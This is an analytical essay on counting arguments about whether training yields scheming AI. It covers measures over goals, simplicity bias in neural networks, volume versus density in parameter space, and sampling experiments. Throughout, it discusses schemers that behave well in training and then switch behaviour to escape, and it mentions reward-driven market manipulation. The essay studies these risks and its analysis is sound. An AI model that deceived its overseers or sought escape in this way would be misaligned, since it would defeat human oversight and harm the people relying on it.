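Goals drawn evenly over detailed outcomes are nearly all perpendicular to human values, but no machine could store one. Even if each outcome were only labeled "good" or "bad", the list would take about 2 × 10^90 bits, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can represent at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) different goals. A typical draw from this distribution is therefore a goal that no AI will ever have. Grouping the outcomes shortens the list, but then the answer depends on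 how they are grouped.

A few features are often enough to describe a real agent's goals. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Two features describe this goal much better than a separate value for every arrangement of the game.

Suppose a goal is a weighted sum of ten features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance across outcomes, and human values are one such sum. If the weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the cosine between a random goal and human values has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32, and about 6% of random goals have a cosine above 0.5. If one feature is "people are alive" and the agent can switch each feature on or off separately, half of all random goals give that feature a positive weight and so lead the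 agent to keep people alive. If the agent can bring about only one feature, the chance that it keeps people alive falls as the list of features grows, as in the earlier count of shutdown and its alternatives. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore get opposite answers by listing different numbers of features.

The third method applies the simplicity prior to programs that specify goals. A computer that read random bits until it had a complete program would produce the same distribution. Although each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the distribution strongly favours goals with short programs.

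If shorter programs are more probable, a goal's probability depends on the programming language. Suppose every program consists of "maximise" and a noun, and each noun takes ten bits. "Helpfulness" then has a probability of 1 in 1,024, like every other noun. In a language with a three-bit code for "whatever the users want", that goal has a probability of 1 in 8. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter. An extra 100 bits barely lengthen a million-bit program, but they can change a goal's probability by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

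Concentration of measure doesn't apply to a distribution that favours short programs, because a program's first few instructions can determine most of its goal. Such a distribution can still make one kind of goal nearly certain through differences in program length. If the shortest program for a harmful goal is 50 bits shorter than the shortest one for a human-compatible goal, the harmful goal is about 10^15 times as probable. Belrose and Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a short description implies a high probability only if the language gives short codes to likely goals, which assumes the answer. A commenter on their essay points out that "use whatever random bits are in memory as the goal" is also a short instruction, so a preference for simplicity could still lead to an arbitrary goal. The same commenter notes that also penalising slow programs would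 make deception less likely, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

The fourth distribution seems closest to today's language models, which learn their concepts from human text. A goal made by randomly combining those concepts might be to gain wealth, revenge, knowledge or a teacher's approval. Thorstad's point about language models' moral understanding applies here, since any current model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But a system can explain a motive without having it, and human text describes cruelty as well as kindness.

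To see how much the concepts' common structure matters, suppose there are 10,000 of them and one shared factor runs from harming people to helping them. If goals vary along this factor with a variance of 1,000, and along each of the other 9,999 directions with a variance of 1, the effective number of dimensions is about 120. Suppose also that a goal is harmful if it falls below zero on the shared factor. Then half of all goals are harmful if the average goal is at zero, and 16% are harmful if the average is one standard deviation towards helping. Adding more concepts does not push either figure towards 0 or 100%. These variances are invented, and finding the real ones would require comparing the goals of many trained models.

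### Is there a reasonable measure that favours people?

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay accepts that a counting argument always needs a measure, but argues that under every measure that seems reasonable, an AI would care about things other than human values.

If "human values" means an exact match, this is true, since every continuous distribution gives an exact match a probability of zero. But it is not very alarming, because a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, as Thorstad points out. For the argument to support a forecast of catastrophe, most goals must be misaligned in a much stronger sense. He suggests that a system might see far too little harm in taking power away from humans, or might value something else so much that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh that harm. It is not obvious that most goals under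 the ten-feature distribution meet either condition.

Critics also answer that this is a counting argument about measures. For almost any set of goals, one measure assigns it 1% of the mass and another assigns it 99%. Saying that most measures make the set small requires a measure over measures, and choosing that measure needs the same justification as choosing a measure over goals.

A calculation makes this precise. Divide goals into 1,000 types, only one of which is compatible with human survival, and draw a probability distribution over the types at random, with all distributions equally likely. The compatible type gets 0.1% on average, and the chance that it gets more than 1% is

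0.99^999 ≈ 0.00004.

Nearly every measure seems to make compatible goals rare, but this result depends on how we divide goals into types. If we use only two types, compatible and incompatible, the same procedure of choosing a measure uniformly at random gives the compatible type a probability of 50% on average, and more than 1% in 99 cases out of 100.

In *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2001) found a related problem in estimating the entropy of an unknown distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, from a few samples. Treating all distributions over K possibilities as equally likely, a natural way to express ignorance, almost fixes the entropy in advance. With 1,000 possibilities, the entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 9.97 bits, yet their formulas give an expected value of 9.36 bits with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

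Proponents reply that some distributions are more contrived than others. They argue that a distribution would need a lot of specific information built into it to make human-compatible goals common, but no special design to make them rare. Critics respond that selection processes do build in specific information. For example, most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution made legs common.

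The information required is small by the standards of training. If compatible goals start with a share of 2^−1000, about 1,000 bits of evidence would raise that share to a half, and 125 bytes of text can hold that many bits. But the data help only if they distinguish between the goals. If a schemer and an honest system would give exactly the same answers throughout training, even trillions of those answers provide no evidence about which one developers have.

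Proponents would have to identify the distributions that training could plausibly produce and show that dangerous goals have most of the probability under each one, including any based on human concepts. Critics would need evidence that training resembles the distribution they propose, since anyone can construct one that favours people. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's results, thinks that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about a system's design, how well it learns, and the environment it trains in.

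### Probabilities that describe training and probabilities that describe ignorance

Suppose developers train the same model 1,000 times, changing only the random seed, and 30 of the resulting systems are schemers. The 3% rate describes the training process, and others could check it by repeating the runs. This kind of distribution is a *process measure*. An *ignorance measure* instead expresses how confident an observer should be, given what they know. If someone tosses a coin and hides it under a cup, the outcome is settled, but 50% is still the right probability of heads for anyone who hasn't looked.

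The *principle of indifference* is the rule that every possibility gets the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope reject it. They argue that dice land on each face a sixth of the time because people make them that way. If we applied indifference to the three angles that describe a die's final orientation, we would expect dice to rest on their corners. We could also divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", and give every event a probability of 50%.

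They also describe a case where counting every possibility equally fails to describe training. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 tables of answers match all the examples. Almost every such table gets nearly all the other problems wrong, since only one of the 19,999 options is right for each problem. Yet the trained network generalised to new problems. The even distribution over tables closely resembles the even distribution over detailed outcomes, because in both, each entry in a huge list is independent of the rest. Neither distribution accounts for networks' bias towards simpler functions.

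The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that are basic to an explanation. If X explains Y, the probabilities for Y have to follow from those for X. Belrose and Pope don't accept this rule, but they consider it the most plausible way to save the principle. They argue that the rule would support counting goals only if an AI had something like a *goal slot*, separate from a general-purpose planner that pursues whatever the slot contains. They think training is unlikely to produce this design, because keeping a planner ready for goals it doesn't have takes a lot of resources. In their view, a goal is mostly a convenient summary of behaviour.

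Their opponents can reply that goals do explain what strategic agents do. A woman buys a plane ticket to New York because she wants to go there, and a capable AI might represent its aims just as explicitly. But the training data and the random initial weights still explain the goals, so under Huemer's rule we would start with the data and the weights.

Some defenders of the pessimistic argument say that it does not depend on randomness in training. Even if training were deterministic and always produced the same goal, they say, the goal would still be a random draw from our standpoint, because nobody knows which training setups lead to which goals. The trillionth decimal digit of π is also fixed, but someone who has never looked it up can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of 10%, and can be almost certain that any 20-digit guess at the digits that follow is wrong.

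This reply removes one objection, since probabilities can make sense for a process that isn't random. But the near-certainty about π comes from mathematicians having computed trillions of its digits and found that each digit from 0 to 9 turns up about equally often. Nobody has a comparable record of the goals of superintelligent systems. Without knowing how training produces goals, an observer doesn't know that it avoids human-compatible ones.

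Ignorance can sometimes justify a confident guess. If one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder and nothing else is known, it is reasonable to be 99.9% sure that any particular resident is innocent. Residents are natural units to count, but a detective would stop treating them as equally likely suspects after learning that one was married to the victim. Goals have no such natural units, and developers' efforts to instil good goals are at least as relevant to which goals an AI has as the marriage is to who committed the murder.

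### Averaging over several distributions

An observer who can't tell which distribution is right can average over the candidates. If distribution i has a probability wᵢ of being the right one, and people survive with probability pᵢ under it, the overall chance of survival is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_kp_k.

Suppose, for illustration, that people survive with probability one in a million if goals are drawn from a distribution over detailed outcomes, 10% if over features, 0.1% if over programs and 84% if over human concepts. Weighting these four probabilities equally gives an average of about 24%.

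Each distribution over goals may concentrate sharply around one answer, but an average of distributions with different answers does not. Drawing from the average of two such distributions is like picking one of them at random and then drawing a goal from it. Adding dimensions makes the answer under each distribution more certain, but it doesn't change the probability of picking either distribution.

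Near-certainty about an outcome therefore requires giving almost all the weight to distributions that make that outcome very likely. Anyone who gives even 5% weight to a distribution under which people almost surely survive can't put the overall chance of survival below about 5%. To be 99.9% sure of catastrophe, someone would have to give all such distributions a combined weight of at most about 0.1%. The same constraint applies to optimists. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less, so they can give at most about 0.1% weight to accounts of training on which scheming is nearly inevitable.

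Averaging also makes it easier to learn from evidence. Nemenman and colleagues tested a family of starting distributions on samples from a source with 1,000 possibilities. When they fixed a single distribution and it was the wrong one, the entropy estimate was "very certain" and incorrect. When they averaged over the whole family, with weights that made all values of the entropy about equally likely, the error fell to around 10% after as few as 30 samples. This worked even though 30 samples give very little information about most of the 1,000 individual probabilities.

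An observer of AI systems could in principle learn just as quickly. Suppose the observer gives equal weight to a distribution under which one system in a million is compatible with human survival and another under which 84% are. Observing one system that is definitely compatible would make the second distribution 840,000 times as probable as the first. But good behaviour doesn't show that a system is definitely compatible, because a schemer would behave well too. If good behaviour is equally likely under both distributions, observing it doesn't change the weights.

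The weights assigned to the candidate distributions are also a choice. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) extends the averaging method to infinitely many possibilities and warns that a starting distribution that is flat over entropy is still not objective. The illustrative figure of 24% also depends on the chosen weights. It drops to 7% if someone adds ten minor variants of the distribution over detailed outcomes and weights all 14 candidates equally, even though this adds no information about AI. The candidates' weights need support from evidence about training. Developers have one firm starting point for this, because they choose the distribution from which they draw a network's initial weights.

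## How random weights map to behaviour, and how training shifts the odds

How the weights are drawn also determines how likely each behaviour is before training. Even if all weight settings are equally likely, some behaviours can be much more likely than others. Training then changes these probabilities.

### The counting argument for overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument for scheming by applying it to overfitting. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that *overfits* (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything with new inputs. In this sense there are "more" networks that overfit, so, other things equal, training should produce one.

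Their test case is the network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. A function here is a complete table of answers. Of the 19,999^100,000,000 possible tables, about 10^430,096,561 match the examples, and only about one in 10^185,000,000 of those gets more than half of the other problems right. Someone who picked one of the matching tables uniformly at random would almost certainly never draw one that can add, as this network learned to do.

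The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those functions fail on new data. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones. People once made this kind of argument seriously. Belrose and Pope cite the observation in a popular 2006 textbook that infinitely many high-degree polynomials pass through any set of data points and that almost all of them are useless anywhere else.

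Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for failing on a held-out set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored less than 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training ended at a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were close to it in parameter space.

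Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether. Some people on both sides of the dispute think the problem is narrower. They say the parody counts the wrong things, because training adjusts weights rather than entries in a table. An even distribution over tables makes every table equally likely. Under a distribution over weights, a table's probability is the share of weight settings that compute it, and those shares can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

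### From weights to functions

The *parameter-function map* assigns to each weight setting the function the network computes with those weights. The architecture alone determines this map, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, stresses in a blog post that the map does not depend on any task.

Many weight settings produce the same function. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network's output stays the same. Many networks use *ReLU* neurons, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron and halving all the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

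A layer of 40 neurons can be reordered in about 8 × 10^47 ways, but this gives complicated functions as many copies as simple ones. Simple functions gain from redundancy mainly because they leave more weights free. As a crude model, suppose each weight a function depends on has to lie in a particular tenth of its range, and all the other weights can take any value. A function that depends on 10 weights then occupies 10^−10 of parameter space, and one that depends on 100 occupies 10^−100. Real networks also have free weights. For example, if a neuron never fires, the weights on its outgoing connections have no effect.

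A function can also gain volume without leaving any weight completely free, if it changes slowly as the weights move. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) derives this for *Langevin dynamics*, a form of gradient descent with constant random noise of equal strength in every direction. The noise keeps the weights moving, and they spend more time near functions that are insensitive to the movement. The paper compares this to choosing points in a disc by uniformly drawing an angle and a distance from the centre. The points crowd together near the centre, where a change of angle moves a point less.

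### A proof for a single neuron

For the simplest network, a single neuron, a short proof establishes the bias. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) considers n inputs that are each 0 or 1, giving 2^n input patterns, and random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative. The number of patterns for which the neuron outputs 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

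With two inputs there are four patterns: 00, 10, 01 and 11. Pattern 00 always gives a total of zero, so the output is 0. If both weights are negative, the neuron never outputs 1. If both are positive, it outputs 1 for the other three patterns. If one is positive and one negative, it outputs 1 when only the positive input is on, and also for 11 if the positive weight has the larger magnitude. So the neuron is equally likely to output 1 for zero, one, two or three of the patterns, each with probability 1/4.

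The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. With the sizes of the weights fixed, we can rank all 2^n subsets of them by total size. If the weights in one subset are negative and the rest are positive, the neuron outputs 1 for exactly as many patterns as there are subsets with a larger total. Each rank occurs once and all sign choices are equally likely, so every count from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely.

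Seven inputs have 128 possible patterns, so the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. If we drew evenly from all tables that start with a 0, we would get that function once in 1.7 × 10^38 draws. About 10^37 of those tables contain exactly 64 ones, and those the neuron can compute have a combined probability of only 1/128. Tables with very few ones or very few zeros are easy to describe, so a bias towards them is also a bias towards simplicity. The paper reports an even stronger bias when the network has a hidden layer.

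### Turning the bias up and down

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for the same bias in a larger network, with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. They drew weights at random and measured each function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 outputs. Every function that came up often was simple. They found a similar pattern in an image network, using 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. In 2024, Teney and three colleagues reported that randomly initialised networks of popular designs also compute very simple functions.

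These studies observed the bias but could not vary it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They built networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. As the standard deviation σ of the initial weights increases, these networks become chaotic and their bias towards simple functions weakens. The researchers drew 100 million random weight settings for each of several values of σ between 1 and 8.

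At σ = 1, a function with a complexity of K bits has a probability of roughly 2^−K, and the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K. These factors oppose each other as density and volume do in a Gaussian, but here they roughly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to have low complexity as high complexity.

At σ = 8, the simplest functions still have about 10^25 times the average probability. But the average over all 2^128 functions is only 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest ones has a probability of about 3 × 10^−14. This bias is too weak to offset the far greater number of complicated functions, so nearly all random networks compute complicated functions, much as nearly all strings drawn uniformly at random are incompressible.

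A short calculation shows how strong the bias has to be. If a function's probability is proportional to 2^−aK, the combined probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^−aK = 2^((1−a)K).

When a = 1, the total probability of all functions with complexity K is the same for every K. When a = 0.9, a single function with complexity 128 is about 5 × 10^34 times less likely than one with complexity 0, but all the functions with complexity 128 together are about 7,000 times more likely than those with complexity 0. Most networks can therefore be complicated even when there is a strong preference for simplicity.

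Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would do no better than guessing on the test patterns. The researchers trained each kind of network from 1,000 random starting points. For simple target functions, networks with σ = 1 generalised much better than networks with σ = 8, although both fitted the training data perfectly. Both generalised badly when the target was very complicated.

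The volumes also predicted much of what SGD found. For each level of complexity, the researchers multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the level's most accurate functions would fit the training data. The result was close to the distribution of complexity among the trained networks. They cite a 2021 comparison by Mingard and three others, which found that SGD and random sampling gave similar probabilities for many datasets and architectures.

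On images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a larger σ again led to worse generalisation. Those networks were too large for the researchers to calculate the predicted distribution, so this is weaker evidence that volume was responsible. The researchers aim to explain only why networks with so many weights generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the optimiser adds.

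The results may also depend on how researchers measure complexity. EleutherAI tried to reproduce the findings of Teney's team using local volume, the size of the region around a network's weights in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. It varied the depth, the type of neuron and the scale of the weights, with 100 random seeds for each combination. If deeper networks and those with larger weights computed more complicated functions, they should have had smaller volumes, but they did not. EleutherAI concluded that no single number is likely to capture a network's biases.

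### Counting the weight settings that scheme

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments for scheming in his talks, agrees that counting functions doesn't work. He gives the example of a set of data points arranged in a line. He says there are a huge number of ways to implement a line, because many different programs draw it and each can contain any amount of text that does nothing. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a learner will memorise the points because there is only one way to implement a line but endless ways to memorise them and do something arbitrary everywhere else. A sound argument has to count all the implementations, and Hubinger says his own arguments were always about parameterisations rather than functions.

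Critics found this hard to reconcile with a talk in which he said there is essentially only one model of a certain perfectly aligned type. If he had been counting weight settings, there would have been infinitely many. He replied that the talk was a very high-level explanation.

He also granted that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do the count effectively, so he uses simpler stand-ins, such as a distribution that favours short or fast programs. His opponents objected that neural networks may behave quite differently from such distributions. They suggested using the *neural network Gaussian process*, which describes the functions that infinitely wide random networks compute. Hubinger welcomed this as the right sort of counting argument, but pointed out that it is hard to get from such low-level mathematics to a property like deception.

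To carry out the count, researchers would have to separate the weight settings that fit the training data into those that scheme and those that don't, then compare the volumes of the two groups. Simple random sampling won't work for a language model. If only one draw in 10^360,000,000 behaves like the trained Pythia 31M, nobody will ever find such a network by chance. Researchers would also need a way to recognise a schemer that behaves perfectly in training. Nobody has measured which group has the larger volume. The parody defeats an argument that counts functions, but it doesn't answer this question.

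### Why a bias towards simplicity does not settle it

If simple functions have more volume, it matters whether schemers are simpler than honest systems, though that may not be enough to settle which is more likely. One argument that schemers are simpler is that a schemer's goal can be very simple, while an honest system needs the particular goal its developers intended.

Carlsmith considers discussions of this argument "problematically vague" about what simplicity means. Hubinger uses the word to mean the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. Mingard and colleagues measured how compressible 128 outputs were, which is a property of behaviour. A schemer and an honest system could have equally compressible behaviour in training and still need very different amounts of code.

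Belrose and Pope think that the known properties of neural networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must switch its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. They also argue that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. This second argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because each step can build on text from earlier steps.

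Simplicity could also work against alignment without any scheming. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that human values may involve many rules, exceptions and subtle distinctions. A rough heuristic that complies with them on most training examples could be much simpler than a system that has learned them. Similarly, in Mingard's experiments, the networks with σ = 1 most often settled on a function simpler than the target. This did little harm when the target was simple, but if good behaviour is complicated, the same bias may favour a simplified version of it.

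### Volume ratio and density ratio

Even if researchers measured how much volume schemers occupy, they would still need to know whether training favours some parts of that volume over others. Scherlis and Belrose derive an equation that separates these two questions.

Let μ₀(A) be the probability that a randomly initialised network is in a region A of parameter space, and let P(A) be the probability that training ends there. At each weight setting θ, let f(θ) be the probability density after training divided by the density before training. Adding up the final probability over the region gives

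P(A) = ∫_A f(θ) dμ₀(θ) = μ₀(A) × D(A),

where D(A) is the average of f over the region. This is the rule that mass equals density times volume, with the initial distribution as the measure of volume. Dividing by the same expression for a second region B and taking logarithms gives

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)].

The log-odds of the two outcomes therefore equal a log volume ratio plus a log density ratio. This holds for any training method for which the terms are defined. Before training, f is 1 everywhere, so the density term is zero. The strong form of the volume hypothesis implies that the density term is still zero after training for regions with the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose also state a weaker form, in which the volume term is larger than the density term. They restrict this form to pairs of regions that fit the training data, because a good optimiser will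 strongly favour a region that fits over one that doesn't.

Regions with equal loss can easily have different densities. For example, rain might fall evenly on a landscape with two valleys whose floors are equally low. Valley A's floor covers 1% of the land and collects 20% of the rain, while valley B's floor covers only 0.1% and collects the other 80%. A's floor has ten times the area but collects a quarter as much water. In base-10 logarithms, the volume term for A relative to B is 1, the density term is log(20/800) = −1.6, and the total is −0.6. Gradient descent without noise is similar because the starting point determines which low-loss region the network reaches.

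Densities also vary within a valley. Gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights much faster in directions where the loss curves more steeply. If two directions have curvatures of 1 and 2 and start with equal spreads, then after five units of time the spreads are e^−5 and e^−10 of their original size, so the wider is about 148 times the narrower. If density depended only on loss, as the strong hypothesis requires, it would be only √2 times the narrower. Noise of equal strength in all directions would eventually correct this, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore think volume is more likely to predict the odds between whole regions than the exact distribution inside one.

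Now suppose that region A has 10^1000 times the volume of region B, but its networks have 0.01 more loss on each training example. If training samples each weight setting in proportion to its initial density times e^(−total loss), then after a million examples the density in A is e^−10,000, or about 10^−4343, times the density in B. The base-10 log-odds of A over B are 1000 − 4343 = −3343, so training is about 10^3343 times more likely to end in B, despite A's much larger volume.

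Suppose instead that A contains schemers that give exactly the same training answers as the honest networks in B. The losses are then equal, so the odds stay at 10^1000 to 1 in favour of scheming, however many training examples are used. If honest networks had the larger volume, the odds in their favour would also stay fixed. Only a tendency of the optimiser that doesn't depend on the loss could change these odds.

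In a network with 31 million weights, region A can have 10^1000 times the volume of region B by being only 0.0074% wider along each weight. If the optimiser favoured B by an average factor of just 1.0001 per weight, the density ratio would be about 10^1346 in B's favour, more than enough to cancel the difference in volume. Both ratios can grow exponentially with the number of weights, so we can infer little about the outcome from one without measuring the other.

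### Free energy

Physicists describe a similar competition with *free energy*, which combines a system's energy with its entropy, the logarithm of the number of ways to arrange its parts. Gravity pulls air molecules towards the floor, where their energy is lowest, but there are far more arrangements in which they fill the room. For networks under Langevin dynamics, the loss acts as the energy. If the volumes are finite, Portilheiro and colleagues find that the probability of a function f eventually becomes proportional to

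exp(−loss(f)/T + log volume(f)),

where the temperature T is the strength of the noise.

Some alignment researchers describe the dispute about AI risk in terms of entropy, which favours a random mind from the space of possible minds, and training, which favours minds that behave as people want. Pessimists expect entropy to dominate wherever training doesn't directly constrain a system, such as in its private thoughts or in unfamiliar situations. Optimists expect training to work in those cases too, and the most optimistic think friendly minds fill large parts of the space anyway.

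Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a more exact version, which draws on Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory*. They compare a simple but misaligned solution u with a complicated, aligned solution v. Each solution has a *local learning coefficient* λ, a measure of complexity that is lower for solutions in broader low-loss regions. For n training examples, if smaller terms cancel, Bayesian inference gives

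log-odds of u over v ≈ n × (loss of v − loss of u) + (λ of v − λ of u) × log n.

The first term grows in proportion to n, and the second only with the logarithm of n. So if u has a higher loss than v, the aligned solution is favoured once there are enough examples, but the simple one can be favoured before that. Suppose, for example, that v's coefficient is 100 higher than u's.

| Training examples | Odds of the simple solution if its loss is 0.01 higher | Odds of the simple solution if the losses are equal |
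|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10^253 to 1 | 10^470 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 1 to 10^338 | 10^530 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 10^3743 | 10^600 to 1 |

The preference switches to the more complicated solution at about 117,000 examples if that solution has the lower loss, but if the losses are equal, more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one. More data therefore helps developers get the complicated behaviour they want only if the simple alternative does worse on some of it.

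This theory is about Bayesian inference rather than SGD, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge, but they cite one experiment in which SGD behaved similarly. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. They first approached a solution with a low coefficient and later settled on one with a higher one. The simpler, low-coefficient solution generalised, which is what developers usually want, while the more complicated one memorised the training problems.

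Volume can also overcome a large difference in loss. If all the weights into one of the later hidden layers of a ReLU network are negative, no neuron in that layer fires, and in a network without added constants the output is zero for every input. The output of such a dead network is still zero after all N weights are multiplied by 2, so doubling the range of the weights multiplies the volume of dead networks by 2^N, which is about 10^301 for only 1,000 weights. Useful networks gain volume far more slowly, because scaling up all their weights also scales up their outputs and spoils the fit. Portilheiro and colleagues proved that as the penalty on large weights goes to zero, the long-run probability that the network outputs only zeros goes to 1, which they call neural "heat death". In 512 simulated runs of a small network without a penalty, the outputs died out over time even though the loss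 went up.

The theorem assumes constant noise that is equally strong in all directions, and enough time for the network to reach equilibrium. SGD meets neither condition in general, and Portilheiro and colleagues leave open what happens without them. Their result still refutes the idea that a much lower loss always outweighs volume, but it does not predict that ordinary networks will die.

Some critics see free energy as a needlessly complicated metaphor that gives no insight into how strong the two effects are. One proponent replied that he meant an actual numerical trade-off between complexity and accuracy, but conceded that the terminology had probably confused people.

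A more serious objection is that the account assumes training favours the right behaviour. If a stock-trading system earns more reward by manipulating the market, low loss favours manipulation, and stronger training pressure makes the problem worse. Defenders of MIRI's view have the same worry about goals in general. The equation for the log-odds still holds in such cases, but a large density term then favours the wrong behaviour. Critics also disagree about whether a preference for simplicity pushes systems towards human values, away from them, or neither.

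For small networks, researchers can test part of the volume account directly by drawing weights at random until some fit the training data.

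## Do most weight settings that fit the training data generalise?

The simplest test of this kind is *Guess and Check*. A computer draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and repeats until one does. The procedure never calculates a gradient, so if the networks it finds do well on new data, gradient descent can't be the reason. The volume hypothesis predicts that they will do about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, because settings that generalise fill most of the region that fits the training data. The rival explanation is that gradient descent itself favours settings that generalise, in which case the networks it trains should do better.

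### Guess and Check

Some evidence already suggested that the choice of optimiser mattered less than many researchers thought. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) replaced the optimiser with pure guessing. They used LeNet, an early image network, with a little over 10,000 weights, to tell apart two kinds of handwritten digit or two kinds of photograph. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that correctly classified all of the 2 to 32 training images. The guessed networks did much better on test images than linear models and, at the same training loss, about as well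 as networks trained with SGD, even though a network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

Guess and Check only works with very few examples. If a random network's answers were coin tosses, one guess in 2^n would fit n examples with two classes, so it would take about 65,000 guesses to fit 16 images and 4.3 billion to fit 32. For larger training sets, Chiang's team used searches that change one weight at a time or try random steps from the best network so far. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A step-by-step search may not find fitting settings in proportion to their volume.

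The tie with SGD also depends on comparing networks with the same training loss. Chiang's team note in their slides that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the tie to SGD's starting weights. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles its outputs but leaves its classifications unchanged. Once those classifications are correct, larger outputs lower the usual classification loss. A network that starts with large weights therefore reaches a very low loss soon after it classifies the training images correctly. Its gradients become tiny and SGD almost stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images.

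With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD networks classified an average of 83.6% of new images correctly, and Guess and Check networks 82.8%. When Peleg and Hein scaled the initial weights to suit the size of each layer, as developers normally do, SGD's average rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check didn't improve, since rescaling a layer doesn't change how a network classifies images. The average guessed network therefore made more than four times as many mistakes as the average trained one. Peleg and Hein found that SGD also did better in two other kinds of network, with up to 32 training images.

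They then started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data. Further training improved almost all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained in the usual way. On these tasks, then, networks as good as the trained ones fill only a small part of the volume that fits. Peleg and Hein got weights that generalised much better still when they trained their narrowest network on 400 images. Those weights also fit the small training sets, but SGD doesn't find them when it has only those sets.

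### Wang-Landau sampling

Pakman and colleagues wanted to know whether the result would change with more data. They could not find out by random guessing, because guesses for 600 images in ten classes would all be right only once in 10^600 attempts. They instead used the *Wang-Landau algorithm*, a method from physics for counting the states of a system at each energy, including states that random sampling would never reach.

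Suppose we want to know how many sequences of 100 coin tosses have 50 heads, how many have 51, and so on up to 100, but don't know the formula. Tossing coins at random will almost certainly never produce 100 heads. The algorithm instead changes a few coins at a time. Each time it visits a group of sequences with the same number of heads, it increases a penalty that makes it less likely to enter that group again. Larger groups need larger penalties for all the groups to be visited equally often, so we can work out the size of each group from its final penalty.

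Pakman's team applied this to networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. The algorithm estimates the *density of states* g(A, Q), which is the number of weight settings that correctly classify exactly A training images and Q test images.

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of scores, and set an update factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in these experiments) and calculate the new scores A′ and Q′.
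3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of scores by f, and record one more visit to that pair.
5. Once the visits are roughly even, for example when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average, reset the visit counts and replace f with its square root.
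6. Repeat from step 2 until the natural logarithm of f is at most 2^−17, or about 0.000008.

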